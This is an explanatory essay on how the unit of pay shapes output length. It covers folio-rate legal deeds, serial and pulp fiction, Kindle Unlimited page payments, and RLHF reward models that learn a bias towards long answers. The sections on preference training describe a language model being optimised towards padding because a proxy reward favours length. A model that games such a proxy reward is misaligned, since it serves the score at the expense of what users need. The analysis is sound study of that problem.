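# How the unit of pay shapes AI output, from verbosity to padding

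## Units of pay and how a language model is rewarded

The unit of pay is the thing counted to determine how much someone earns, such as words, clicks or minutes of video watched. A freelance writer paid ten cents a word earns 100 dollars for a thousand-word article and 200 dollars for one twice as long, even if readers prefer the shorter one. A chatbot such as ChatGPT earns nothing, but its training can have a similar effect. A scoring program rates the chatbot's answers, and training makes the kinds that score well more common. If longer answers score higher, the chatbot's answers get longer. In both cases, people wanted good writing but rewarded a proxy, a measurable stand-in for quality.

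### Paying for the countable part of a job

In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, the management scholar Steven Kerr (1995) updated his 1975 catalogue of organisations that pay for one behaviour while wanting another. In one example, a large insurance company wanted its claims staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. New staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!", because policyholders complain when they receive too little but usually keep quiet when they receive too much.

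Kerr offers several reasons why such schemes are so common. Managers like simple numerical standards, and some parts of a job, such as a professor's publications, are far easier to see than others, such as teaching. The employer may also be getting what it wanted all along, whatever it claims. Kerr does not think that rewards explain everything people do at work, but calls the employer "only a fortunate bystander" when employees do the job well because they care about it.

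These anecdotes share a pattern, but they don't settle how an employer ought to pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers an answer based on an economic model. An employer (the "principal") hires a worker (the "agent") for a job with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Pay is $w = ax + b$, where $x$ is measured output, $a$ is the rate per unit and $b$ is a fixed sum. The worker divides effort among the parts to maximize pay minus the personal cost of the effort. A higher rate leads to more work in a job with one part, but when two parts draw on the same hours, a higher rate for one also takes hours away from the other.

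An example with invented numbers shows how far this can go. A writer has ten hours to divide between adding words to an article, at 500 words an hour, and checking its facts. The article's value to the magazine is 24 dollars times the hours spent adding words times the hours spent checking, so an unchecked article is worth nothing.

| Payment | Hours adding words | Hours checking | Words | Writer's pay (dollars) | Worth to the magazine (dollars) |
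|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cents a word | 10 | 0 | 5,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Ten cents a word, with two hours of checking enforced | 8 | 2 | 4,000 | 400 | 384 |
| Flat fee | 5 | 5 | 2,500 | 400 | 600 |

At ten cents a word, a writer earns 50 dollars for an hour of adding words and nothing for an hour of checking, so a writer who cares only about money never checks. Cutting the rate to one cent does not help, because an hour of adding words still earns five dollars and an hour of checking still earns nothing. An editor who can enforce two hours of checking gets a usable article, though at a small loss. Under the flat fee, the writer earns the same however they divide the ten hours, so they have no reason to refuse the even split the editor wants.

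The flat fee is better here partly because the example assumes the writer will work the ten hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly make a similar assumption, that people take some pleasure in working up to a limit and need an incentive only beyond it. Their Proposition 1 states that, under this assumption, if part of the job is essential but impossible to measure, the best contract of this form is a fixed wage, with $a$ set to zero. The result holds even for a worker who does not mind risk. If the writer would not work without an incentive, payment by the word looks much better. It also looks better when the two activities help each other, for instance if adding a paragraph on a new subject forces the writer to look things up. In the model, the more one activity makes the other easier, the stronger the case for paying by the measured one.

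Piece rates suit some kinds of work. *Incentivizing Engagement* (Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment on journalists' pay, summarises earlier research in which a move from hourly wages to piece rates often raised productivity by 20 to 50 percent. It adds that piece rates tend to work well where tasks are simple and inputs are easy to monitor, a description that fits writing poorly.

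Yet publications do pay by the word, and Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest why a freelancer might work on those terms while a staff reporter at the same publication earns a fixed wage. Their explanation depends on who owns the lasting asset that the work builds up or wears down. An independent worker who owns the asset already has a reason to look after it, and so can be given a strong incentive to produce without neglecting it. For a freelance writer, the asset is presumably a reputation, which would suffer if editors noticed that the articles were padded.

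### From a rater's choice to a score

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. After training a model on a very large body of text, developers train it further to give answers that people like. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers ask people to choose between answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes the resulting preference data as a proxy signal.

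A single item of preference data consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label that records which answer the rater preferred. Many thousands of such items go into training a second program, the reward model. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top, so that instead of more text it produces one number for any prompt and answer. To connect those numbers with the raters' choices, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

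$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for an answer $y$, and $e$ is about 2.718. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, where $\succ$ means "preferred to" and the vertical bar means "given". This probability is 50 percent when the scores are equal, about 73 percent when $y_1$ leads by one point, and about 88 percent when it leads by two. Lambert points out that only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same probability as scores of 102 and 101.

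Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the choices that raters actually made. For each pair the model incurs a loss of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If the preferred answer leads by one point the loss is 0.31, and if it trails by one point the loss is 1.31. Nothing in the procedure asks why a rater preferred an answer. Suppose that raters, faced with two answers of equal quality, pick the longer one six times in ten. The score gap that best fits their choices is then $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points in favour of the longer answer. Nobody decided to pay for length, but the reward model now does. (The effect is real as well as possible: Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found a strong correlation between reward scores and length.)

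The chatbot itself now comes back in. In this stage its name is the policy. It writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with high scores become more likely. The quantity that the training tries to make as large as possible is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

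The symbol $\pi$ is the policy, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is the set of probabilities it gives to all possible answers to a prompt $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The outer average is over prompts drawn from the training set $D$, and the inner one is over answers $y$ that the policy generates. The first term is the average reward. The formula subtracts the KL penalty from it, which grows as the policy departs from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model it started as. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures this departure as the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and large when the policy often generates answers that the starting model would almost never have generated. $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

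The penalty is included because reward models are fallible. Lambert describes how, without some restraint, a policy can produce repeated text, stray characters or sudden changes of language. Most implementations in 2026 still include the penalty. GRPO is one of several algorithms that optimize this objective. Another method, DPO, trains a model on the same pairs without a separate reward model.

How much does a slight taste for length among raters matter by the end of all this? The objective has a known optimum, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, state as

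$$\pi^{\star}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy $\pi^{\star}$ multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that rises steeply with the reward (the sign $\propto$ means "in proportion to"). In the earlier example, raters pick the longer answer six times in ten. If the starting model is equally likely to write a short answer and an equally good long one, then with $\beta = 1$ the best policy favours the long answer by 1.5 to 1, which matches the raters' preference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the chatbot writes the long answer 98 percent of the time, although raters preferred it only 60 percent of the time.

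Singhal and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04 in their standard runs, which by the same calculation would shift the odds much further. The calculation is only a guide, because a training run may not reach the optimum and the right comparison depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every reward, for example, has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Still, the calculation shows that the strength of a bias in the raters and its strength in the trained model are different quantities.

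Developers train the reward model to predict choices between existing answers, but they need it to steer a policy towards new ones. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's book, calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

### Length, verbosity and padding

An answer's length is a count of its words, characters or tokens. Calling an answer verbose is a judgment that it uses more words than its content needs. Padding is material that is of no use to the reader but raises the count that somebody pays for or rewards. The term is narrower than verbosity because it implies a cause.

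*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that ordinary models' average answers to benchmark questions grew about 2.2 times longer each year, and those of reasoning models, which write out their working first, about five times longer. These figures don't measure how much of the growth was waste, because a correct proof may need all of the long working that leads to it.

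Measuring verbosity, as opposed to length, requires some idea of how long an answer should have been. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 304 prompts that need only a very short answer with the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and sufficient. It then counts how many more characters a chatbot uses. If "Canberra" is enough, a 200-character reply about the capital of Australia has an excess of 192. The typical excess varied about tenfold across 76 models, and it often included a restatement of the question, a generic caveat or an opening like "Great question!" The method works because the prompts are simple. People would not agree on the shortest sufficient answer to a request to explain a tax rule or plan a funeral, so the excess would have no clear meaning.

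Even clearly verbose text may not be padding. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) sorts wordy replies into five types and finds that they tend to occur when the model is uncertain. People who don't know an answer may also talk around it, even when they aren't paid by the word. Calling a chatbot's surplus text padding requires evidence that the reward encouraged it, and length alone is not enough.

A longer answer is better when the extra words give the reader something they need, such as a missing step, an exception to the rule or the third of three things they asked for. Answers can also be longer than necessary. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) reports a method of stopping answers early that cut the number of tokens by 47.6 percent on three small models, with quality still competitive. But an answer that ends neatly can still omit information the user requested, and a fixed length limit makes this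 more likely. The people rating answers also sometimes benefit from length. Lambert gives the example of Starling Beta, a 2024 chatbot whose answers grew longer in preference training. It rose ten places on Arena, a public site where users vote between answers, and Lambert thinks the extra length did help those users.

Lambert generally explains longer answers by saying that average users often like them, and that a long answer can feel more thorough or trustworthy to somebody judging quickly. Kerr's remark about employers who secretly get what they want applies to the first reason, because if users like full answers, a reward for length is partly a reward for something they value. The second reason is closer to the case of the insurance office, where the measure included only the errors that people noticed.

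### Where the comparison with pay breaks down

Paying a writer and training a chatbot have a similar mathematical structure. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker maximises pay minus the cost of effort, much as preference training maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. Without the incentive, the worker does whatever amount of work is pleasant, and the chatbot stays as it was. In both cases, a reward for one measurable feature shifts behaviour towards that feature until the extra effort or penalty outweighs the gain.

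Unlike a freelancer, who knows the rate and can plan around it, a language model receives no money and need not want its reward. In RLHF, the reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the policy. The formula for the optimal policy raises the probability of some answers and lowers that of others, and it contains no term for desire or for knowledge of the scheme. A closer human parallel might be an editor who keeps rehiring whichever freelancers happen to file long copy. After a few years the magazine's articles are longer, even if no writer ever worked out why they were rehired. Some model might still come to represent its reward and pursue it, but answers can grow longer without that.

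The writer in the table neglected facts because ten hours spent on words left no time to check them. A language model has no working day to divide, and a long answer may be perfectly accurate. The multitask model therefore gives good reason to expect more of whatever earns reward, but weaker reason to expect everything else to get worse, so researchers would need to measure whether accuracy suffers.

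Another difference is that a piece rate is stated openly, while a reward model learns what to reward from examples. Before the experiment that Balbuzanov and colleagues ran, a Kenyan news site paid its writers 100 shillings, about 96 US cents, for each published article. Anyone could read that rate, and the firm could replace it, as it did for some writers when it began to pay them by the click. What a reward model has learned is harder to identify because, as Lamparth and colleagues explain, many different reward functions fit the same set of preferences, however large the set. One may reward completeness and another length. If complete answers are usually long, the raters' choices alone may not reveal which of the two the model has learned.

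Economists' favourite remedy for padding, a flat fee, doesn't work in training. An editor who pays a flat fee still receives an article. The equivalent in training would be a reward model that gives every answer the same score, and the policy would learn nothing from it because only differences in score matter. Developers therefore have to keep rewarding results and try to find the effect of length on a score that isn't broken down into parts.

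## English legal documents charged by length

In the mid-nineteenth century, English solicitors charged by the folio for preparing a deed, the document that transfers or leases land. A folio was a set number of words, seventy-two in some kinds of work and ninety in others. A client who thought the bill too high could take it to a court official called a taxing master, who could reduce it, but taxing masters also assessed charges by the folio. In 1854, The Spectator's *Law Costs* described the test for deeds as "Length, and length alone".

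Copying by hand was also charged by length. The *Court of Chancery (Ireland) Act* of 1823 required the court's officers to pay their copying clerks at least a penny halfpenny for each sheet of seventy-two words. An official table of probate fees in The Gazette let solicitors charge extra for copying out a will that had pencil marks on it. The charge was three shillings and sixpence for up to ten folios of ninety words, then fourpence for each further folio. A solicitor could therefore charge 3s 6d for copying such a will of 900 words and 6s 10d for one of 1,800 words.

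In February 1865, Lord Westbury, who as Lord Chancellor was the country's senior judge, complained that the solicitor "is paid by the yard" instead of for skill, care, time and labour. He said this led to much of the "verbosity and tautology" of legal documents, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. When his bill to change the system was debated again (Hansard, *No 15 Second Reading*), he gave the example of a deed of a hundred folios, or 7,200 words. He said it might be better at twenty folios, but the solicitor who shortened it would receive a fifth of the fee.

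In 1855 Lord Lyndhurst, a former Lord Chancellor, pointed out that a solicitor who halved the length of a deed by "bestowing great pains" on it lost half the pay. *A Needle of Sense in a Haystack of Law*, an article from Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words*, quotes him.

According to the article, the barrister Herman Prior, who wrote a manual of short deeds, described a less direct effect of the folio rate. Solicitors sent drafting to specialists called conveyancers, who had reason to fear losing work if their concise drafts removed most of the solicitors' income. If Prior was right, long drafting could spread even among conveyancers who never thought about the rate, because those who wrote at length got the work.

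### Sixteen sheets of paper

Judges were trying to shorten legal documents long before that. In November 1593 a dispute over the River Lee reached the Star Chamber, a royal court at Westminster, with very long papers. Hawarde's *Les reportes del cases in Camera Stellata, 1593 to 1609* reports that the written questions for witnesses alone ran to four yards of parchment, and that the judges asked for a remedy. The Lord Keeper, who presided, ruled that a plaintiff whose bill of complaint exceeded sixteen sheets of paper had to pay for copying the excess for the defendant's use. A defendant whose answer was too long had to do the same for the plaintiff. If the judges found unnecessary matter even within the sixteen sheets, the party at fault had to pay costs.

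The rule changed who paid the copying charge but not the charge itself, so the copyist still earned more from a longer document. Before the rule, it seems, each side bought its own copy of the other side's documents, so long-windedness cost the opponent money. Afterwards, the party that caused the excess paid for it. When a charge starts at a fixed length, as some length penalties in AI training do, nobody needs to decide which words were necessary. But it ignores padding below the limit, which is presumably why the Lord Keeper added the part about unnecessary matter.

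The Court of Chancery, which heard disputes over trusts and land among other things, acted against lawyers and clerks as well. Rawlins prints its ordinances of 1596 in *General Orders, Rules, Means, and Suggestions, for the Remedy of Sundry Abuses* (1831). A barrister who signed a needlessly long pleading faced a fine of forty shillings or more, on top of whatever earlier orders imposed on the client. Another ordinance required fifteen lines on every sheet of a paper copy, written "orderly and unwastfully", probably because clerks charged by the sheet and had learned to spread the writing out to fill more sheets with the same words.

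The most famous punishment came the same year, in *Mylward v Weldon*. The plaintiff's side filed a replication, a reply to the defendant's answer, that filled 120 sheets when 16 would have held everything relevant. The court ordered the warden of the Fleet prison to cut a hole in the middle of the document and put the head of Richard Mylward, who had written it, through the hole. The warden was then to lead him bareheaded around Westminster Hall while the courts were sitting, with the written side facing outwards.

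This story, popular with writers on legal verbosity, may have nothing to do with pay. The blog post *Lawyers Never Learn*, on The Laboratorium, quotes the order with some omissions, and the quoted passages condemn the length as an abuse without mentioning fees. Mylward was the plaintiff's son, and he confessed to both composing the replication and writing out the formal copy. These facts fit an over-eager relative at least as well as a professional padding a bill.

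The fines and the spectacle seem to have had no lasting effect in Chancery. The National Archives' *Records of Equity Side* describes a long drift towards "increased convolution and verbosity", and quotes John Wesley's late eighteenth-century complaint of 42 large pages for a story that needed 40 lines. It also reports that the Six Clerks, who received and filed the court's pleadings, earned huge fees from supplying wordy copies to the parties and the court. They kept their offices until 1842 and received compensation from public funds when they lost them.

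Ten years later Parliament went further with the *Court of Chancery Act 1852*, which put the court's remaining officers on salaries and ended several allowances for copying. Any officer who went on taking fees privately faced a penalty of 500 pounds and dismissal. Salaries like these are close to the fixed wage that works best under the multitask model when an employer can't measure an essential part of the job. The Act removed the officers' financial interest in long documents, but solicitors were not on the court's payroll, and the folio rate for deeds continued.

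### Short forms that solicitors could decline

Lord Brougham, another former Lord Chancellor, had meanwhile tried to shorten the deeds themselves. Two Acts of 1845, one for sales of land and one for leases, set out standard clauses in two columns, with a short version beside the traditional full one. Under section 1 of the *Leases Act, 1845*, the short version had the same legal effect as the full one when used in a deed made under the Act. According to the Spectator's *Law Reform*, published that August, the covenants (binding promises) in a deed of sale fell from 191 lines to 16, and the form of a lease from 114 lines to 19.

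Brougham also dealt with the fee. Section 3 of the Leases Act, as given in the Irish Statute Book, required the taxing officer to consider "not the length of such deed" but only the skill, labour and responsibility involved, so in principle a solicitor could use the short lease and still keep most of the fee.

Few did. By 1854, The Spectator was reporting that both forms "have been little resorted to". It described this as unsurprising, since the Acts were optional and lawyers decided whether to use them. Merton White's *The Conveyancing and Law of Property Act, 1881*, a barrister's guide published by Shaw and Sons in 1882, likewise calls Brougham's attempt unsuccessful. Butt, in *Modern Legal Drafting*, describes the reformers' 1845 predictions as "hopelessly optimistic". These are all judgements, though, and none of the three sources counts how many deeds used the short forms.

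The Acts removed length from the fee calculation only for deeds made under them. Everything else still earned the folio rate, so a solicitor choosing between the forms was comparing a known fee for the long one with an official's estimate for the short one. Anyone who suspected that the estimate would be lower had a financial reason to stay with the long form. The fact that solicitors still wrote long deeds after the Acts therefore doesn't rule out pay as an obstacle.

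There were other reasons to keep the long wording. In 1846 a correspondent signing as "A Conveyancer" objected that the short forms were obscure and that a small departure from the official wording might be dangerous. The Spectator's *Short Deeds* replied that a deed which failed under the Act would still be valid under the ordinary rules, as far as those rules allowed, and that longer deeds were more likely to contain copying mistakes. This is a good answer in principle, but a solicitor whose client's title to a house depended on the deed might still have preferred wording that the courts had already examined.

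Scottish lawyers behaved differently, according to a letter from Edinburgh that The Spectator published later that month, also under the heading *Short Deeds*. The letter described a new Act on the transfer of mortgages that replaced ten or fifteen pages of stamped paper with a few lines. Its writer had just lent 11,000 pounds on an existing mortgage and estimated that his expenses were about 20 pounds lower than they would have been under the old system. The short form was optional in Scotland too, but the official who kept the register knew of no case since the Act in which anyone had used the old one. An experienced Edinburgh solicitor told the writer that the profession had reason to welcome the change, since short deeds left almost no room for error, and that only the clerks who "fattened" on copying fees need regret it.

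This letter is the best evidence here that lawyers will give up length even when it costs them money, but it is only one letter, about one kind of deed, written a few months after the law changed. Scottish lawyers may also have had less to lose than English ones. The Spectator replied to the conveyancer that Scottish officials took the value of the property into account when they reviewed a lawyer's charges, so a shorter deed need not have reduced the fee in proportion.

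### Finding something else to charge for

Lawyers argued for decades about what should replace length as the basis for solicitors' charges. In 1854 Brougham proposed extending the skill-and-labour rule to every deed. The Spectator admitted that skill was hard to value, but thought experienced taxing masters would get it right in most cases, whereas under the existing system they must be wrong in nine out of ten.

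Lord Cranworth, then Lord Chancellor, was much gloomier. In a March 1855 debate recorded in Hansard, he agreed that solicitors should receive what their work deserved, but said it was difficult to find out how much that was. He had consulted judges, a taxing master and leading practitioners, and had given up. He thought paying solicitors a percentage of the property's value was "perfectly preposterous", because a question involving 100,000 pounds might take very little time.

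Westbury's bill of 1865 would have avoided the problem by letting solicitor and client agree a price in advance. Lord Chelmsford, another former Lord Chancellor, objected that a client could not know what the work was worth, while the solicitor knew exactly and would make sure he got at least as much as under the old rates. He also pointed out that the bill kept the charge by the folio for everyone who made no agreement. The Lords rejected the bill by 23 votes to 21.

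The change came with the *Solicitors Remuneration Act, 1881*, which allowed senior judges and the heads of solicitors' societies to issue orders setting fees as a percentage, a lump sum, or a fixed sum for each document "without regard to length". The Act only permitted such orders, but White expected charges to stop depending on the number of folios.

One of the new options was commission on the value of the transaction, which was much the same as the idea Cranworth had found preposterous. His objection was fair, because the price of a field is a poor measure of the skill that went into the deed. But as a unit of pay, value had an advantage over the folio, because a solicitor could not make the field more valuable by writing a longer deed.

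### Whether the folio rate made deeds long

Deeds may have become shorter after 1881, but it is hard to tell whether the new fees were the cause, because Parliament passed another law that year that shortened deeds in a different way. The *Conveyancing Act 1881*, which took effect at the start of 1882, read the usual clauses into a deed automatically. A seller who conveyed land "as beneficial owner" was now taken to promise, among other things, that the seller had the right to sell and that the buyer would enjoy the land undisturbed. Many other standard terms applied unless the parties said otherwise.

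The Spectator's *Lord Cairns' Conveyancing Act*, from January 1882, confidently predicted that deeds would be "much shortened", but noted that the description of the land, which often took up half a deed, would still have to go in. White was less sure that lawyers would adopt the Act, because a deed would no longer show all its terms on its face. One section of the Act is headed "Protection of solicitor and trustees adopting Act", which suggests that somebody expected solicitors to worry about liability if they left out the old words.

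So any drop in length after 1882 could be due to the fees, the implied clauses, or both. These sources also don't show whether there was a drop, or how large it was. The line counts from 1845 compare two versions of the same clauses in a statute, and Westbury's hundred folios were an illustration. None of the sources measured a series of real deeds over the years, which would be needed to see whether length followed the fee.

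Without such a series, the argument depends largely on timing. Chelmsford told the Lords in 1865 that Westbury had "mistaken the effect for the cause". Officials had gained the power to review bills that covered only conveyancing in 1843, he said, and leases and settlements were just as wordy long before that. In his account, conveyancers kept the old forms because judges had tested them and any change might create a flaw. The officials then chose the folio as the fairest basis for fees on documents that were already long.

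Cranworth replied that a good deal of conveyancing had already come under review before 1843 because it was mixed up with litigation. Chelmsford's argument has a larger gap, because even if officials set no rate before 1843, unreviewed solicitors may well have charged by length out of custom. The Spectator's 1845 article complains of payment by length while also saying that conveyancing bills still escaped official review. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Chelmsford's date.

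That article also gives the order of events that seems most plausible. Conveyancers first used extra words because they lacked knowledge or confidence in their own judgement, and payment by length then made the habit worse. Later deeds grew longer still by repeating earlier ones word for word. If this is right, the folio rate discouraged the people best placed to shorten deeds from doing so, but it did not make deeds long in the first place.

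Lawyers kept writing in this style after they stopped being paid by length. Butt lists ten influences on traditional drafting, including habit, respect for precedent and fear of negligence claims, and counts payment by length among those that are now "largely historical". He rewrites a 92-word clause about drains from a contemporary English conveyance in 26 words. The drafter was not paid by the folio for the other 66. But to remove them safely, a lawyer has to know, for instance, that "reserving" can replace "excepting and reserving", and Butt thinks few would be bold enough to try.

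## Fiction paid by the line, the word and the page read

Newspaper publishers had a reason to resist padding even when they paid writers by length, because a reader who got bored with a novel could stop buying the paper. A client who needed a deed, by contrast, had to accept it at whatever length the solicitor wrote it.

*Roman-feuilleton et écriture collaborative* (Bes Hoghton, 2025) describes how two new Paris dailies, La Presse and Le Siècle, started printing novels in instalments in 1836 to keep their subscribers. Newspapers commonly paid for these serials by the line. In *De la littérature industrielle* (1839), the critic Charles-Augustin Sainte-Beuve complained that writers paid this way had stretched their style like cloth pulled too tight, with empty words, idle descriptions and redundant adjectives. Some wrote their serials entirely in dialogue, because even a short reply counted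 as a full line. He claimed that one well-known writer would ask for two francs a line.

Sainte-Beuve made no counts, and he also described a pressure towards length unrelated to writers' pay. Advertising a new book cost about 1,000 francs whatever its size, so booksellers demanded two volumes instead of one to recover the money. If French novels did get longer in the 1830s, payment by the line was only one possible reason.

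Later writers attached the dialogue story to Alexandre Dumas. Shmoop's study guide *The Count of Monte Cristo Writing Style*, for example, attributes his long stretches of dialogue to payment by the line but gives no source. The complaint goes back at least to Sainte-Beuve, but he named no writers, and *The Three Musketeers* did not appear until 1844, according to the encyclopedia entry *Alexandre Dumas (père)*. The story may have started as a general complaint that people later applied to the most famous serial novelist.

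None of the works cited here offers a letter, contract or witness to show that Dumas wrote short lines of dialogue because he was paid by the line, though the belief is understandable. According to Time's *Books*, Dumas at his height earned more per line than any other writer in France. In his *Twenty Years After*, the servant Grimaud answers one question with "I cannot tell you" and the next with "I cannot explain myself", each on its own line. But such dialogue could have other causes. Dumas also wrote plays, and Bes Hoghton lists plentiful dialogue among the standard ingredients of newspaper serials, along with constant reversals and endings that made readers wait for the next day's paper. The scholarly chapter *Ce que causer veut dire* mentions his way of "tirer à la ligne", a French idiom for padding out copy, but it is describing his chatty columns of 1853 in Le Mousquetaire, a newspaper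 he ran himself.

Eugène de Mirecourt, a contemporary, made a better-supported charge against Dumas, that he accepted more orders than he could meet and had collaborators write novels for him. Dumas sued for libel and Mirecourt went to prison, but The New York Review of Books reports that many of the accusations were true. A writer whose name sold newspapers could earn far more by selling another novel than by adding one-word replies to dialogue.

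Popularity could lengthen a serial too. Bes Hoghton writes that Eugène Sue and his publisher planned *The Mysteries of Paris* as two volumes, and that the Journal des Débats bought it for 26,500 francs. Readers liked it so much that it grew to ten volumes.

### Dickens and the thirty-two-page part

Most of Charles Dickens's novels came out in monthly parts, and his publishers paid him for each part of 32 printed pages, not by the word, according to The Dickens Project's *Was Dickens Really Paid By The Word?* A typical novel had twenty parts and took nineteen months to publish, because the last two parts came out together. The blog Two Nerdy History Girls (2014) suggests that the myth that he was paid by the word may come partly from his early work as a freelance reporter, as such reporters were called "penny-a-liners".

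Fine Books & Collections' *Rare Book Mythbusters #1* puts the payment at 20 pounds for a part of about 18,800 words. That is about a farthing, or a quarter of a penny, per word, but Dickens did not earn more by adding words. He later received 200 pounds a part for *Martin Chuzzlewit*, plus a share of the stock and future profits, according to an 1890 newspaper article in the archive Papers Past.

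If Dickens had cared only about saving effort, he would have filled his 32 pages with short lines of dialogue, which use fewer words. The length of his novels followed their format. His monthly novels averaged 357,000 words, according to The Victorian Web, and his weekly ones were about 40 percent as long. A contract for twenty parts still obliges a writer to fill them. Some critics claim that Dickens dropped old tales into his early novels to meet deadlines, but Robert Patten's 1978 study of Dickens and his publishers, quoted by The Victorian Web, treats this as a more sophisticated version of the same myth.

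### A cent a word

American pulp magazines, which sold cheap genre fiction, paid by the word. From the mid-1920s to the mid-1930s, most paid a cent a word or less, according to Reynolds in *The Past Is Not as Rosy as You've Been Led to Believe*. Stars earned more. The Pulp Magazines Project's *Publishers' Checks to Pulp Authors* gives rates of five to ten cents a word for Edgar Rice Burroughs and Zane Grey in the early 1920s.

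*The Poetics of Science Fiction*, a work of literary criticism, blames payment by the word for the way pulp characters rarely say something without saying it "savagely" or "meditatively". The novelist Ann Leckie disagrees in *The Poetics of Science Fiction and being paid by the word*, pointing out that magazines limited the length of stories, so an editor would cut or reject a padded one. She thinks the loose adverbs and repetitions come from haste, because pulp writers made their money by selling as many stories as possible, which meant writing fast and hardly revising.

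The figures mostly support her. At a cent a word, a hundred extra adverbs earned a dollar. Reynolds reports that the pulp writer Frank Gruber sold 55 stories in 1935 for $10,000, or about $182 each. Editors also had budgets. In 1939 the publisher Harry Steeger spent about $600 on all the stories in an average issue, which bought 60,000 words at a cent a word, so a bloated story would have displaced another writer's work.

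But Gruber's career doesn't entirely fit her account. From 1932 to 1934 he sold 107 pieces for 815 dollars, less than eight dollars each on average. His 1935 stories were often long enough to count as novelettes or novellas today, and he had presumably also found better-paying magazines. Paying by the word can therefore lead a writer to choose longer forms, even if it doesn't lead them to add adverbs to their sentences.

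The British science fiction writer R. L. Fanthorpe is often cited as having padded for money. Leckie describes him as writing hundreds of novels within a few years, some in days, apparently by free-associating into a tape recorder. He received a fee for a novel of a particular length, and when he reached that length he ended the story. Fanthorpe reportedly said he wrote this way because he was paid by the word. Leckie replies that a longer novel would not have earned him more, whereas finishing sooner let him start the next one.

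She is right about any words beyond the required length. But Fanthorpe was paid only if he reached that length, so anything he added just to reach it was still padding. The fixed length also explains the abrupt endings, since a per-word rate would have given him no reason to stop.

### Kindle Unlimited changes its unit

Amazon launched Kindle Unlimited, a subscription library of ebooks, in July 2014 at $9.99 a month. Self-publishing authors can enrol a book if they sell the ebook only through Amazon, and they are paid from a monthly fund. In the first year, Amazon paid the same amount for any borrowed book once the subscriber had read 10 percent of it. My Money Blog reports payments of $1.80 per loan in July 2014 and $1.39 in November.

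A reader reached the 10 percent mark one page into a ten-page story, but a 400-page novel earned nothing until they had read 40 pages. Overland's *Welcome to the jungle* reports that authors noticed this and started offering ten-page stories, though it gives no figures. Authors could also split a novel into parts and collect a payment for each.

On 1 July 2015 Amazon switched to paying for pages read. Its announcement, which BroadwayWorld reproduces, explained that authors had asked for pay that better matched the length of books and how much of them customers read. The formula is

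$$\text{payment} = F \times \frac{p}{P}$$

where $F$ is the month's fund, $p$ is the number of pages of an author's books that subscribers read for the first time that month, and $P$ is the total for all authors. Packer, in *Long reads to pay off in Kindle Unlimited pay-per-page system*, predicted the first month's rate by dividing July's initial fund of 11 million dollars by the 1.9 billion pages that subscribers had read in June, which gives about 0.58 cents a page. The actual rate for July was 0.5779 cents, according to Written Word Media.

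The table applies that rate, and the recent flat rate of about $1.38 that Packer gives, to one subscriber who reads everything to the end. A book that Amazon counts as 530 pages has about 100,000 words.

| Book | Flat rate per loan (dollars) | Rate per page (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 40-page novella | 1.38 | 0.23 |
| 530-page novel | 1.38 | 3.06 |
| The same novel in ten 53-page parts | 13.80 | 3.06 |

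The new rule removed the reward for splitting a novel, and it paid more than the old one when a subscriber read more than about 240 pages of a book. The Fussy Librarian's *Big changes on Kindle Unlimited royalties* suggested that novella writers bundle several works into a collection of at least 200 pages. A bundle earns no more per page than its parts do, so bundling helps only if readers who finish one story go on to the next.

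The Authors Guild warned that the change could slash the earnings of poets and children's authors, in a statement that Published to Death (2015) reposted. The Guild also objected to the fund itself, because when the total is fixed, one author can earn more only if others earn less. Fortune (2015) reported that other authors worried the rule would favour cliff-hangers over more complex books.

Pages read are still a better proxy for what readers want than words written. If padding makes people give up on a book, the writer isn't paid for the pages they don't reach. But the writer earns as much when someone skims a page to find out who the murderer is as when they enjoy it. Video sites that pay for minutes watched have the same problem.

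Nieman Lab (2015) expected longer books to pay better, and some authors found that they did. The crime writer Stefania Mattana told Overland that her shorter works had started earning less and her longer ones more. These reports cover income and don't measure whether books got longer. A researcher could measure that by comparing the length of new books inside and outside the programme before and after July 2015. Even then, some of the increase might come from authors who stopped splitting their novels, which would make each book longer without increasing the total number of words written.

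### Pages that nobody read

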